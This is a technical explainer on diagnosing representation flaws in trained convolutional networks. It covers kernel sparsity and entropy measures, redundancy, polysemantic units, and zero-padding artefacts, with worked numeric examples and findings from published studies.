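# Discovering representation flaws in convolutional layers of trained networks

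## Convolutional layers and the kinds of flaw they can contain

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network for images and other data arranged in a grid. It passes an image through a series of layers, most of which perform the same simple operation, convolution, using different numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images, so nobody decides in advance what a given layer will detect. People usually evaluate the trained network by measuring the share of unseen test images it classifies correctly. This measures only the final output, so a network can score well even if some of its filters never activate, others duplicate each other, and a supposed detector of one thing responds to something else.

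### A convolution in numbers

A kernel is a small grid of weights, most often 3×3. For example, a kernel might have three rows that all read −1, 0, 1, and a 5×5 grey image might have five rows that all read 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, making it dark on the left and bright on the right. Convolving the two means laying the kernel over each 3×3 patch of the image, multiplying each weight by the pixel under it, and adding up the nine products. Over the leftmost patch, where every pixel is 1, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0. One step to the right, the patch includes a column of 3s and the sum is 9 − 3 = 6. The next step also gives 6. This kernel therefore detects vertical edges where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right.

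The kernel fits into the 5×5 image at three positions across and three down, so the output is only a 3×3 grid. This loss adds up over many layers. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 kernels reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200, discarding 30% of the image and anything of interest at its edges. The common remedy is zero padding, which adds a frame of zeros around the input. A frame one pixel wide enlarges the 5×5 image to 7×7, so the output is 5×5, the size of the original. Each of its middle rows is now 3, 0, 6, 6, −9. The 6s mark the real edge, while the 3 and the −9 come from the jump between the picture and the zeros around it, where the picture has no edge.

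Most CNNs then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The middle rows become 3, 0, 6, 6, 0. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map.

Real layers have many input channels, with three for a colour image and often hundreds deeper in the network. A filter is the full stack of kernels, one per input channel. Each kernel produces a grid, and the layer adds these grids position by position, along with a constant, to make one feature map. A layer with 128 filters therefore has 128 output channels, and each channel, treated as a single detector, is a unit. Some papers call a unit a channel or a neuron, and some call a single kernel a filter. For example, the 1.4 billion "filters" that Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected from 647 trained networks in *CNN Filter DB* are each one 3×3 kernel.

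Stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. At a stride of 2 it skips every other position, and the padded example shrinks to 3×3, with middle row 3, 6, 0 after the ReLU. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output width o for an input of width i, a kernel of width k, padding p and stride s:

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. For the example, (5 + 2 − 3) / 2 + 1 = 3. A 6×6 image also gives 3, because 2.5 rounds down to 2, so the kernel never reaches the last padded row and column. Rounding also leaves padding unused on two sides in a layer of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN that researchers usually train on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the PyTorch version, this layer turns 56×56 maps into 28×28 maps. It applies 128 filters to 128 input channels at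 stride 2, so it has 16,384 kernels.

### Representation flaws and why test accuracy can miss them

A representation flaw is a defect in what a layer encodes, judged against a stated purpose such as accuracy, robustness or interpretability. The phrase comes from two 2018 papers, the first of which used it more narrowly. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) looked for "representation flaws" caused by biased training data. They trained a CNN to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces, including smiling, black hair and wearing lipstick. When they masked the mouth in a photograph or pasted another mouth over it, the lipstick score hardly changed, because the network was relying on other parts of the face.

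Test accuracy did not reveal this. The network's error was 8.1% for lipstick and 4.5% for double chin, against an average of 11.1%, yet both attributes were among the four with the most biased representations. (The measure of bias compares the relationships between attributes inside the network with relationships that people have stated.) Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that test images may share the bias of the training images. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 faces, half of them with lipstick, and that 480 of the 500 lipstick wearers also wear eye make-up, while only 20 of the others do. A network that predicts lipstick from eye make-up alone then scores 96%. It is wrong on all 40 faces that have only one of the two, but 40 faces are easy to overlook. Auditing the dataset cannot replace examining the layers either, since the degree of bias in the data was not proportional to the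 degree of bias in the trained network.

In the second paper, a survey titled *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) used the phrase more broadly. They made the search for "potential representation flaws in conv-layers" part of a general research direction, the diagnosis of CNN representations. They also applied the phrase to a method that sorts images into thousands of groups by their position in a network's feature space and then has people check whether each group is pure. Researchers mostly study other defects under other names, such as degeneration, spatial bias, polysemanticity and redundancy, but the definition above covers them too.

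| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate kernels | Most kernels in a layer are near zero, nearly all alike, or indistinguishable from random numbers | Drawn as small pictures, the kernels look blank, repeat one pattern at different strengths, or look like noise |
| Feature-map artefacts | Padding, stride or similar arithmetic shapes the activations | Lines or bands near the border that stay put when the image changes and appear even for a blank image |
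| Mixed (polysemantic) units | One unit responds strongly to two or more unrelated patterns | The images that activate the unit most fall into separate groups with nothing evident in common |
| Duplicate units | Several units carry the same information | Feature maps that match except for their scale, or units whose strongest images show the same thing |
| Missing or wrong relationships | The network treats related attributes as unrelated, or unrelated ones as linked | Evidence for two unrelated attributes, such as black hair and smiling, comes from the same part of the face |
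| Spurious cues | The network relies on something that accompanies the right answer without being a valid reason for it | A unit that matters for a class responds to a background or a watermark, or the score survives when the object itself is altered |

The rows overlap. For example, kernels that are nearly alike can produce duplicate units, and a spurious cue often shows up first as a wrong relationship.

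### When a flaw is a defect

Duplicate units are a defect if the goal is a smaller network, but they may be part of the reason large networks work well. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) randomly deleted units from the 512-unit last hidden layer of a wide CNN. About 100 units were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. Additional units mostly repeated existing features, each copy with its own small error, and averaging over the copies lowered the error on test images. The copies appeared only in networks that were wide enough, fitted their training data fully and were trained with a penalty on large weights, so the finding does not show that every duplicate is useful.

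Duplicates can also protect against damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that removing two units together from a small fully connected network for handwritten digits reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate reductions, as one would expect if either unit can compensate for the loss of the other. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) treats redundancy as an intrinsic property of such representations that contributes to robustness, rather than as a leftover to remove.

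Mixed units can be defended on similar grounds. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), mixing may be an efficient code for a layer with more features to represent than dimensions, provided each feature is rare, because two rare features that share a unit seldom occur together. The same work acknowledges that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a shortage of dimensions is not the only cause of mixing, so a mixed unit is not by itself evidence that a layer has too few dimensions.

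Whether sensitivity to the image border is a flaw depends on the application. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, found that about 2% of the filters they examined in ResNet-50 detect the padding, and they leave open whether this is desirable. It could help when objects usually appear in the same part of the frame, but hurt when they can appear anywhere. Similarly, a learned relationship is wrong only relative to what someone has declared right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that uses rosy cheeks as evidence of lipstick. The two are indirectly related, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to allow this.

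Some flaws are harmful by any standard. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of 7% when it lay in a band affected by padding artefacts. When they shifted the same scene up or down, the detector found the light with a high score. Other flaws only make a network hard for people to interpret, though they can look worse on inspection. In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, removing an easily interpreted unit that served the digit 1 almost exclusively lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Removing another unit, which contributed to many digits at once, lowered it by 44.5 points, so deleting the least interpretable unit as a repair would have badly damaged the network.

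Some flaws fall between these, doing no harm on the present task but possibly doing some later. Networks can produce the same output and still differ internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where people bred images by selection, the other from ordinary training. In the first, changing a certain weight smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas weight changes in the second tend to distort the picture incoherently. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, then retrained such pairs repeatedly on one part of their input and measured the error on the rest. Networks of the first kind forgot substantially less. Both studies used tiny networks that were not CNNs, so they show that networks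 with equal performance can differ in ways that matter later, but not how often this happens in image classifiers. The closest evidence for CNNs is a comparison by Gavrikov and Keuper, which found that ImageNet models trained to resist adversarial attacks have more varied kernels, and fewer near-zero ones in their deeper layers, than ordinary models. They conclude that degenerate kernels make a network less robust and less suitable for retraining on a new task, though the comparison cannot establish whether the kernels are the cause.

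### The order of examination

It makes sense to begin with checks that need little data or computation and to keep the more demanding ones for whatever still looks suspect. The least demanding need only the network's weights. Gavrikov and Keuper's measures of near-zero and repetitive kernels, for example, require no images, so they suit a downloaded network whose training data are unavailable. They have no universal threshold, however, and a layer that stands out is only a candidate for closer study.

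A blank image has no content, so any pattern in its feature maps must come from the network's own arithmetic and weights. Alsallakh and colleagues used blank images to make border artefacts stand out. With some padding methods, a blank image gives entirely flat maps, so for those methods they averaged the maps over 30 random images instead.

With ordinary unlabeled images, one can also record every unit's activations, compare units with each other, and collect each unit's concept examples, meaning the images or patches that activate it most strongly. The recorded activations also help identify dead filters. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) counts a filter as inactive if its activation never exceeds 10⁻¹² in absolute value over the whole training set. A filter that is inactive on a few hundred images may not be dead, since those images may not contain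 the pattern it detects.

Describing thousands of units by eye is slow, but a second model can do much of the work. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, pass each unit's concept examples through a model such as CLIP, which maps images and text into a common space, and average the results into one vector per unit. About 30 examples per unit sufficed on ImageNet. An older method, Network Dissection, needs a large set of annotated images for the same purpose. However, the SemanticLens vectors depend on how the second model represents similarity. That model may represent the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish as one concept, while a network that has to tell the two animals apart uses them quite differently.

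To check relationships between attributes, people have to judge which relationships ought to hold. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attributes. Forty face attributes make 780 pairs, of which Zhang and colleagues labelled 597. Labelling pairs is still far less work than labelling a new training set.

Causal tests come last. The basic one is ablation, which involves removing a unit or fixing its activation and measuring the change in the network's output. Measuring the effect on accuracy requires labelled test images and a new run through them for every unit removed. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so testing each unit in that layer separately takes about 102 million image evaluations. Removing one unit at a time can also miss a unit that matters, because a duplicate may still supply the same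 signal. Removing units in pairs would catch such cases, but the layer has about 2.1 million pairs, too many to test without first using checks that need less computation to make a shortlist.

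## Checking the filter weights without images

The filters in the first layer are the easiest part of a network to inspect. They act on the red, green and blue channels of the image, so each filter can be drawn as a small colour picture from its weights alone. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined AlexNet, the CNN that had set a record on ImageNet the year before. Its first layer had 11×11 filters with a stride of 4. They covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and some looked "dead".

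Filters in the second layer act on feature maps instead of colours, so Zeiler and Fergus had to run images through the network and project the strongest activations back to pixels. The projections contained aliasing, which is false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. In their own network they reduced the first-layer filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2, which gave fewer dead features and a cleaner second layer. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1%. The new network also had denser connections in three later layers, so the first-layer changes may not account for the whole improvement.

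They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters grew until they dominated the rest. They fixed this by scaling down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1. This fault is easy to miss if the drawing software stretches every filter to full contrast, because weak and strong filters then look equally vivid. Using one colour scale for the whole layer avoids the problem.

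Deeper layers hold too many kernels to look at one by one. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3×3 kernels across 16 layers, so a person checking them needs summary statistics.

### Sparsity and entropy

Gavrikov and Keuper describe each layer by two numbers. The sparsity S is the share of kernels in which every weight is near zero:

S = (number of kernels with all weights between −ε and ε) / (c_in × c_out)

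Here c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) set ε at one hundredth of the largest absolute weight in the layer. If that weight is 0.5, a kernel counts as near zero when none of its nine weights exceeds 0.005 in absolute value.

S does not show where the near-zero kernels are. In a layer with 128 filters, a sparsity of 0.5 could mean that 64 filters are blank, or that every filter ignores half of its input channels. Only the blank filters are useless as detectors, so the near-zero kernels are worth counting filter by filter.

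The entropy H measures how varied the kernels are. The calculation has five steps:

1. Write each 3×3 kernel as a row of nine numbers, and stack the n rows into an n×9 matrix X.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, which removes the layer's average kernel.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which factors the result into three matrices, UΣVᵀ. The nine rows of Vᵀ are patterns called principal components, and a weighted sum of them, plus the average kernel, rebuilds any kernel in the layer. The nine singular values σᵢ in Σ measure how much the kernels vary along each pattern.
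4. Convert the singular values into shares of the total variance: âᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σ₉²).
5. Compute H = −Σ âᵢ log₁₀ âᵢ, counting any zero share as zero.

Suppose three components account for all the variance, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.151, 0.157 and 0.140, so H is about 0.45. H is largest when all nine components have equal shares, at log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95, and is 0 when a single component accounts for all the variance.

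If a layer contains only copies of the vertical-edge kernel (three rows of −1, 0, 1) at different strengths, one component describes them all and H is 0. If half of the kernels are rotated 90° to detect horizontal edges, and both halves have the same spread of positive and negative strengths, two components share the variance equally and H is 0.30. Independent random weights have no common pattern, so their variance spreads almost evenly over all nine components and H is near its maximum. A very low H therefore suggests that kernels are repeated, while a very high H suggests that the layer was trained too little or not at all.

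How high is too high depends on the size of the layer, because a handful of random kernels will favour some pattern by chance. Gavrikov and Keuper drew sets of random kernels in sizes from 2 to about two million, 1,000 times for each size, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropy they saw:

T_H(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

Gavrikov and Keuper call a layer random if its H exceeds T_H(n). The threshold is about 0.72 for 16 kernels and 0.94 for 192, the number in a first layer with three colour channels and 64 filters. For the ResNet-50 layer with 16,384 kernels, it is 0.95, only about 0.004 below the maximum. In large layers, the test therefore detects only weights with practically no structure and misses a layer that has learned a little. It can still reveal gross errors. An untrained network exceeds the threshold in every layer and has almost no near-zero kernels, which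 helped the two researchers discard models whose trained weights had failed to load.

The calculation can mislead in two ways. First, step 2 removes whatever all the kernels have in common, so if every kernel is the same strong pattern plus a little noise, only the noise remains and the layer looks random. Looking at the average kernel as well reveals the shared pattern. The average kernel can also be lopsided and so shift activations to one side, as the next section explains. Second, large kernels count for more than small ones. In a layer of 10,000 kernels, 100 whose weights are thirty times as large as the others' account for about 90% of the variance. If those 100 are alike, H is low no matter how varied the other 9,900 are. Scaling every kernel to the same size and repeating the calculation reveals such cases, but near-zero kernels must be removed first because scaling would turn them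 into full-strength noise.

### Values in trained networks

The 647 networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection perform 11 kinds of task, from classification to depth estimation, and have 21,436 layers with 3×3 kernels. The mean H is 0.69. It falls with depth, from about 0.75 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last, so a value of 0.5 is ordinary near the output but low near the input. The mean S is 0.12, but few layers are close to that value. Fewer than 1% of the kernels are near zero in 56.5% of layers, and more than half are near zero in 9.9% of layers.

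To see what causes degeneration, they trained standard architectures on image sets far too simple for them, such as CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. These networks had many more near-zero kernels than ImageNet classifiers. The difference grew with depth, and H approached 0 in the deeper layers. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, which has as many images but 100 classes. Degeneration therefore depends on how well the network's size suits the task, and an architecture that shows little degeneration on ImageNet may be full of near-zero kernels after training on a few thousand simple images. Networks for medical images were an extreme case in the collection, with very high sparsity over the last 80% of their depth.

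High entropy is not always a sign of poor training, however. The kernels of GAN discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones, were close to random. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that this is because the generated images are so good by the end of training that the discriminator can no longer tell them from real ones.

For low diversity and high sparsity, they recommend choosing cut-offs case by case. When they tried to exclude degenerate layers from a later analysis, they used cut-offs of 0.5 for H and 0.14 for S, based on averages in their own collection. With those cut-offs, the share of degenerate layers in a group of networks was not clearly related to how much the group's kernels differed from those of other groups. Without a justified cut-off, the most useful comparison is with layers at the same relative depth in networks of the same family, trained on a similar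 task.

Degenerate layers also do not necessarily lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with nine layers reached 94.8%, one with 50 layers 93.8% and one with 152 layers 93.5%. The deeper networks had far more capacity than the task needed, yet scored only about a point lower. They do waste memory and computation, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest pruning them, which means deleting the weights that contribute least.

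### Kernels in adversarially trained networks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that cause a network to misclassify it. Adversarial training includes such altered images in the training data to make the network robust to them. Gavrikov and Keuper first compared robust ImageNet models with a mixed collection of others, so differences in architecture could have affected the result. Their follow-up removed most of this problem by comparing 71 robust models with ordinary models of the same 13 architectures. In the ordinary models, a single component accounted for 67% of the variance in kernel shapes. In the robust models, the variance was spread more evenly across components, and there were fewer near-zero kernels.

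The follow-up also adds a measure of whole filters. Flatten each filter, with all its kernels, into one long vector wᵢ and scale it to length 1. The orthogonality of the layer is then

O = 1 − Σ |wᵢ · wⱼ| / (c_out (c_out − 1))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different filters. The product wᵢ · wⱼ is 0 for filters with nothing in common and 1 or −1 for filters that differ only in scale or sign. Suppose that a layer has three filters, two of them identical and the third orthogonal to both. Two of the six ordered pairs contribute 1 and the others 0, so O = 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means that no two filters overlap, and 0 means that all of them are scaled copies of one another. In robust models, orthogonality rose with depth almost everywhere, while in ordinary models it eventually declined.

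Because O is an average, it can hide individual duplicates. In a layer with 128 filters, one pair of identical filters lowers O by about 0.0001. Finding individual duplicates requires comparing filters pair by pair, which a later section covers.

The differences between robust and ordinary models were large on CIFAR-10, smaller on CIFAR-100 and slight on ImageNet. One reason may be that ordinary ImageNet models already have varied kernels with few blanks. These ordinary models are still easy to attack, and Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that good kernels alone do not make a network robust. Better scores on these measures also do not correspond to higher accuracy on unaltered images. The robust models averaged 86.9% on CIFAR-10, against 92.2% for the ordinary ones, and 60.7% on ImageNet, against 78.5%.

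The first layer is an exception to the general pattern. In almost all the robust models, it contained many filters that add up the colour channels with different weights and don't detect any edge or texture. Gavrikov and Keuper hypothesize that these filters and the ReLU together act as a threshold that can remove small perturbations. For example, where a filter's output is well below zero, the activation after the ReLU is zero with or without the attack. When they compared the activations for an original and an attacked image, the perturbation had disappeared from whole regions, such as the cat or the background. Someone looking only for variety might therefore mistake these repetitive filters for a flaw.

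### Repetition as a normal result of training

Training normally produces some concentration on a few patterns. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) uses the discrete cosine transform to split every 3×3 kernel in ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older CNN, into nine fixed patterns. One pattern is a uniform average, two are gradients from one side to the other, and the rest are finer. The vertical-edge kernel, for example, is purely a gradient. In random kernels, all nine patterns have equal shares of the energy (the sum of the squared weights), while in the trained networks the average and the gradients hold most of it. Because the nine patterns are the same for every network, this method can also identify what the kernels in a low-entropy layer have in common and compare layers directly.

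Repetition can also occur within a single filter. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) applies principal component analysis, the method behind H, to the kernels of one filter at a time and records the share of variance that the first component explains. In VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, many filters consisted of one "blueprint" kernel repeated at different strengths across the input channels. To exploit this repetition, the paper proposes layers that store one blueprint per filter and a single strength for each channel. The calculation also helps to explain a low H, but a layer can still have a high H if each filter repeats a different blueprint. A low H means that different filters share patterns too.

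### Depthwise and larger kernels

T_H applies only to 3×3 kernels, and many recent CNNs use larger ones in depthwise layers, which have one kernel per input channel. ConvNeXt V2, for instance, uses 7×7 kernels. One can compute H from their 49 weights, but the maximum becomes 1.69 and the constants in T_H no longer hold. The entropy is also informative only if a layer has many more kernels than each kernel has weights, and the first depthwise layers of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny have just 96 kernels each.

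In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) instead compare such kernels with a catalogue of known patterns. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on more than a million 7×7 kernels, and did the same for 5×5 kernels. The autoencoder compresses each kernel to a code, a single number between 0 and 1. To test a kernel, they generate patterns from 10,000 evenly spaced codes and find the closest match, ignoring brightness and scale. The kernel counts as recognised if its cosine dissimilarity to that pattern, which is 0 for a perfect match, is below 0.3 for 7×7 kernels or 0.2 for 5×5 kernels. Most recognised kernels resemble a spot with a surround of opposite sign, a cross, or an edge.

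The method recognised 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny but only 57% in ConvMixer, whose weights look noisier. Babaiee and colleagues report that more accurate models generally have more recognisable kernels, but their figures for ConvNeXt V2 models trained on the standard ImageNet set show the opposite. Accuracy rises from 83.0% for Tiny to 84.3% for Large and 86.3% for Huge, while the share of recognised kernels falls from 97% to 91% and 82%. Unrecognised kernels are therefore worth inspecting, but a low share of recognised kernels does not mean that the network is poor. The autoencoder also fitted 3×3 kernels badly, so it cannot replace H for networks like ResNet-50.

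A later experiment shows how little variety depthwise kernels need. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, searched for a small set of 7×7 patterns that could stand in for all the kernels of a trained network. They replaced each kernel with the closest version of one pattern, multiplied by one number and shifted by another, and removed patterns step by step as long as accuracy held up. Eight remained. With these eight and no retraining, ConvNeXt V2 Huge fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, although it had started with 49,632 different kernels. They then trained networks from scratch with the eight patterns frozen, so that only a constant added to each kernel could change:

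| Network | Kernels in the original | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary training | ImageNet accuracy, eight frozen patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 81.8% |

The frozen patterns helped considerably on small datasets, raising the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt trained on 3,680 photographs of pets from 36.3% to 66.4%. The patterns do not have to come from a trained network. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) replaces them with eight filters built from mathematical formulas for blurring and taking differences, and reports that a reduced ConvNeXt reaches almost the same ImageNet accuracy with these filters as with learned kernels.

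Low diversity therefore barely reduces these networks' accuracy, probably because the 1×1 layers can combine a few basic patterns in many ways. The choice of patterns matters far more. When Babaiee and colleagues replaced the trained kernels with versions of eight random patterns, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. A measure of diversity alone could not distinguish the eight good patterns from the eight random ones. The result may not hold for ordinary convolutions, where the same weights have to detect spatial patterns and mix channels.

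### Layers of 1×1 kernels

Of the 53 convolutional layers in ResNet-50, 36 have 1×1 kernels, which contain no spatial pattern for H to measure. Such a layer is a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and its singular values measure how strongly it passes on different combinations of channels. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) lists several tools for evaluating layers this way without any data. The best known is WeightWatcher, which uses eigenvalues, the squares of the singular values. In these tools, a heavy tail, meaning some eigenvalues far above the rest, counts as evidence that a layer is well trained.

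The shape of the matrix complicates this. If an M×N matrix contains random weights with variance 1/N, its largest singular value is close to 1 + √(M/N) when the matrix is large. This gives 2 for a square matrix but 1.5 for one with a quarter as many rows as columns, so a singular value of 1.8 would be a sign of learned structure only in the second. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, correct for this by measuring smaller matrices of one fixed shape taken from every layer. They report that the correction made the diagnosis of layers more accurate in several fields, including image classification, and led to better training settings for individual layers. ResNet-50 needs such a correction because many of its 1×1 layers have four times as many input channels as output channels, or the reverse.

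*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses the same random limit to divide the weights of vision transformers, image networks with a different design from CNNs, into a random part and a structured part. The paper presents this division as a modelling device and does not claim that trained weights are literally noise plus a simple signal. According to earlier work that the Weibull paper cites, most singular values of trained matrices stay close to those of random weights, and the deviations are concentrated at the extremes. A mostly random-looking spectrum is therefore normal for a trained layer, but one with no values beyond the random limit is suspicious.

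## Finding activations that depend on position instead of content

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh et al.) investigates why a traffic-light detector found a light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, after the car's movement had shifted the light slightly up or down. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so a small shift should move the activations without weakening them. Zero padding caused the miss, because its effect grew from layer to layer until it reached the detection score.

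### How zero padding hid a traffic light

When a kernel whose three rows all read −1, 0, 2 is applied to a 5×5 feature map in which every activation is 1, the output away from the border is 3, the sum of the nine weights. At the left border, the −1s fall on the zero padding and the output rises to 6. At the right border, the 2s fall on the padding and the output is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The middle row is therefore 6, 3, 3, 3, 0, although the input was uniform. A second layer with the same kernel turns this row into 18, 0, 9, 0, 0. Without borders, all five values would be 9. The distorted band is now two pixels wide on each side instead of one, and every further 3×3 layer widens it by another pixel. After a layer with a stride of 2, each of those pixels also covers twice as much of the original picture in each direction.

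The left and right borders differ in this example because the kernel is lopsided. In a real layer, the effects of kernels that are lopsided in different directions partly cancel out. If the average kernel is still lopsided, the layer as a whole has stronger activations along one border than along the opposite border.

Alsallakh and colleagues found both effects in the detector. When they fed it an image of zeros, the first layer's maps were uniform because the zero padding matched the image. The constants that the first layer adds made its output differ from the padding, so the second layer's average map had a one-pixel border that differed from the interior. The border thickened over the following layers, and by the eighth layer lines were spreading inwards. Several layers had lopsided average kernels, and the lines differed between sides of the map.

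The detector scores small objects at 45×80 positions, using the 512 feature maps of its 11th layer. At each position it computes one score for "traffic light" and one for "background". Even for the blank image, a band of positions near the top had higher background scores and much lower traffic-light scores than the rest. This band is therefore a spatial blind spot where real traffic lights are harder to detect, and the light there in the test scene scored only 7%.

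### A procedure for finding position artefacts

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (2021), developed the investigation into a general method. Together with the score map from *Mind the Pad*, it has five steps:

1. Feed the network an image without natural content. A constant grey, black or white image makes faint lines and grids visible. Random noise is better for padding methods that copy values from the map. A third option is a constant image with one simple object on it.
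2. Average the feature maps of each layer. Patterns that recur in many maps reinforce each other, while the rest partly wash out.
3. Inspect the individual maps of any layer whose average has lines, bands or grids.
4. Average the kernels of each layer and check whether the result is symmetric about its centre.
5. Place an object at many positions, one image per position, and plot the network's score for each as a map.

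Step 3 matters because an average can hide which units are affected. In DeepLab-V3, a network that assigns a category to every pixel of a street scene, most of the maps in one late layer were constant for a zero image, but several contained multiple lines, which also appeared with real photographs. The same layer had another artefact: a single object in an image activated nine separate, equally spaced areas. The spacing matched the layer's dilation, the gap between a kernel's weights that lets it cover a larger area.

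Step 5 connects the artefact to the output. For the traffic-light detector, the score map had low values exactly in the blind band. Changing the padding from zeros to a mirror image of the map's edge made the score map nearly uniform, apart from a regular ripple caused by the fixed grid on which the detector places its candidate boxes. Average precision, which summarises how many lights the detector finds and how many of its detections are right, rose from 49.58% to 57% after retraining with mirror padding. These figures count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 50%. At a 20% threshold, average precision rose only from 80.24% to 83.20%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better-placed boxes. The zero image had already shown that the artefacts distorted the boxes as well as the scores.

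A score that varies with position can also have other causes. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a network may never have had to recognise objects in the corners. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with generated background, and pasted the objects back in either the centre or the top right corner. When the objects were 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, a standard ResNet-50 classified 38.6% correctly in the centre and 32.5% in the corner. At 112 pixels, the gap was smaller, with 65.9% correct in the centre and 64.2% in the corner. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and needs no zero padding, had a similar drop for the small objects, from 44.8% to 39.4%. Padding cannot explain the transformer's drop, and it may not explain much of ResNet-50's.

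The surrounding scene can also create weak areas. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to paint a robot at random places on the road, then tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes and is not purely convolutional. The misses clustered in different places in different scenes. A band caused by padding stays in the same place when the scene changes, so repeating step 5 on several backgrounds distinguishes padding effects from scene effects. If the weak area does not move but the blank image has no artefact there, the training photographs are a more likely cause than the padding.

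Shifting a whole photograph is a simpler version of step 5, but it leaves an empty strip along one side, and a black strip is a kind of zero padding. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tiling copies of the photograph into a mosaic, shifting the mosaic, and cropping a piece of the original size.

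Position artefacts can also mislead someone studying a network for other reasons. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a large network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system from video. They recorded activations at single positions in the feature maps of its convolutional layers and grouped them by their responses. One group responded strongly to every stimulus, which looked like a major difference from the mouse, whose retina has no such unselective neurons. The group disappeared when they sampled only the central regions of the maps, because it had consisted of padding artefacts at the edges. They found the same artefacts in a second, unrelated model of the visual system.

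### Image sizes that use the padding evenly

The mirror-padded traffic-light detector still had trouble at the right and bottom borders because its input size left some of the padding on those two sides unused.

Whether this happens follows from Dumoulin and Visin's formula for the output width, o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1, where i is the input width, k the kernel width, p the padding and s the stride. The layer uses all of its padding if the division needs no rounding, and solving for i then gives the condition:

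i = s(o − 1) + k − 2p

With a stride of 2, 3×3 kernels and a padding of 1, this becomes i = 2o − 1, so the input width must be odd. ResNet-50 halves its maps five times. Its first layer has 7×7 kernels and a padding of 3, but k − 2p is again 1, so the same rule holds at all five steps. An image 225 pixels wide satisfies it, because the five input widths are 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, and the final output is 8 wide. With the usual 224 pixels, the input widths are 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, which are all even. The kernels in each of the five layers then don't cover the last column of padding on the right or the last row at the bottom. In general, the image's width and height must each be one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257.

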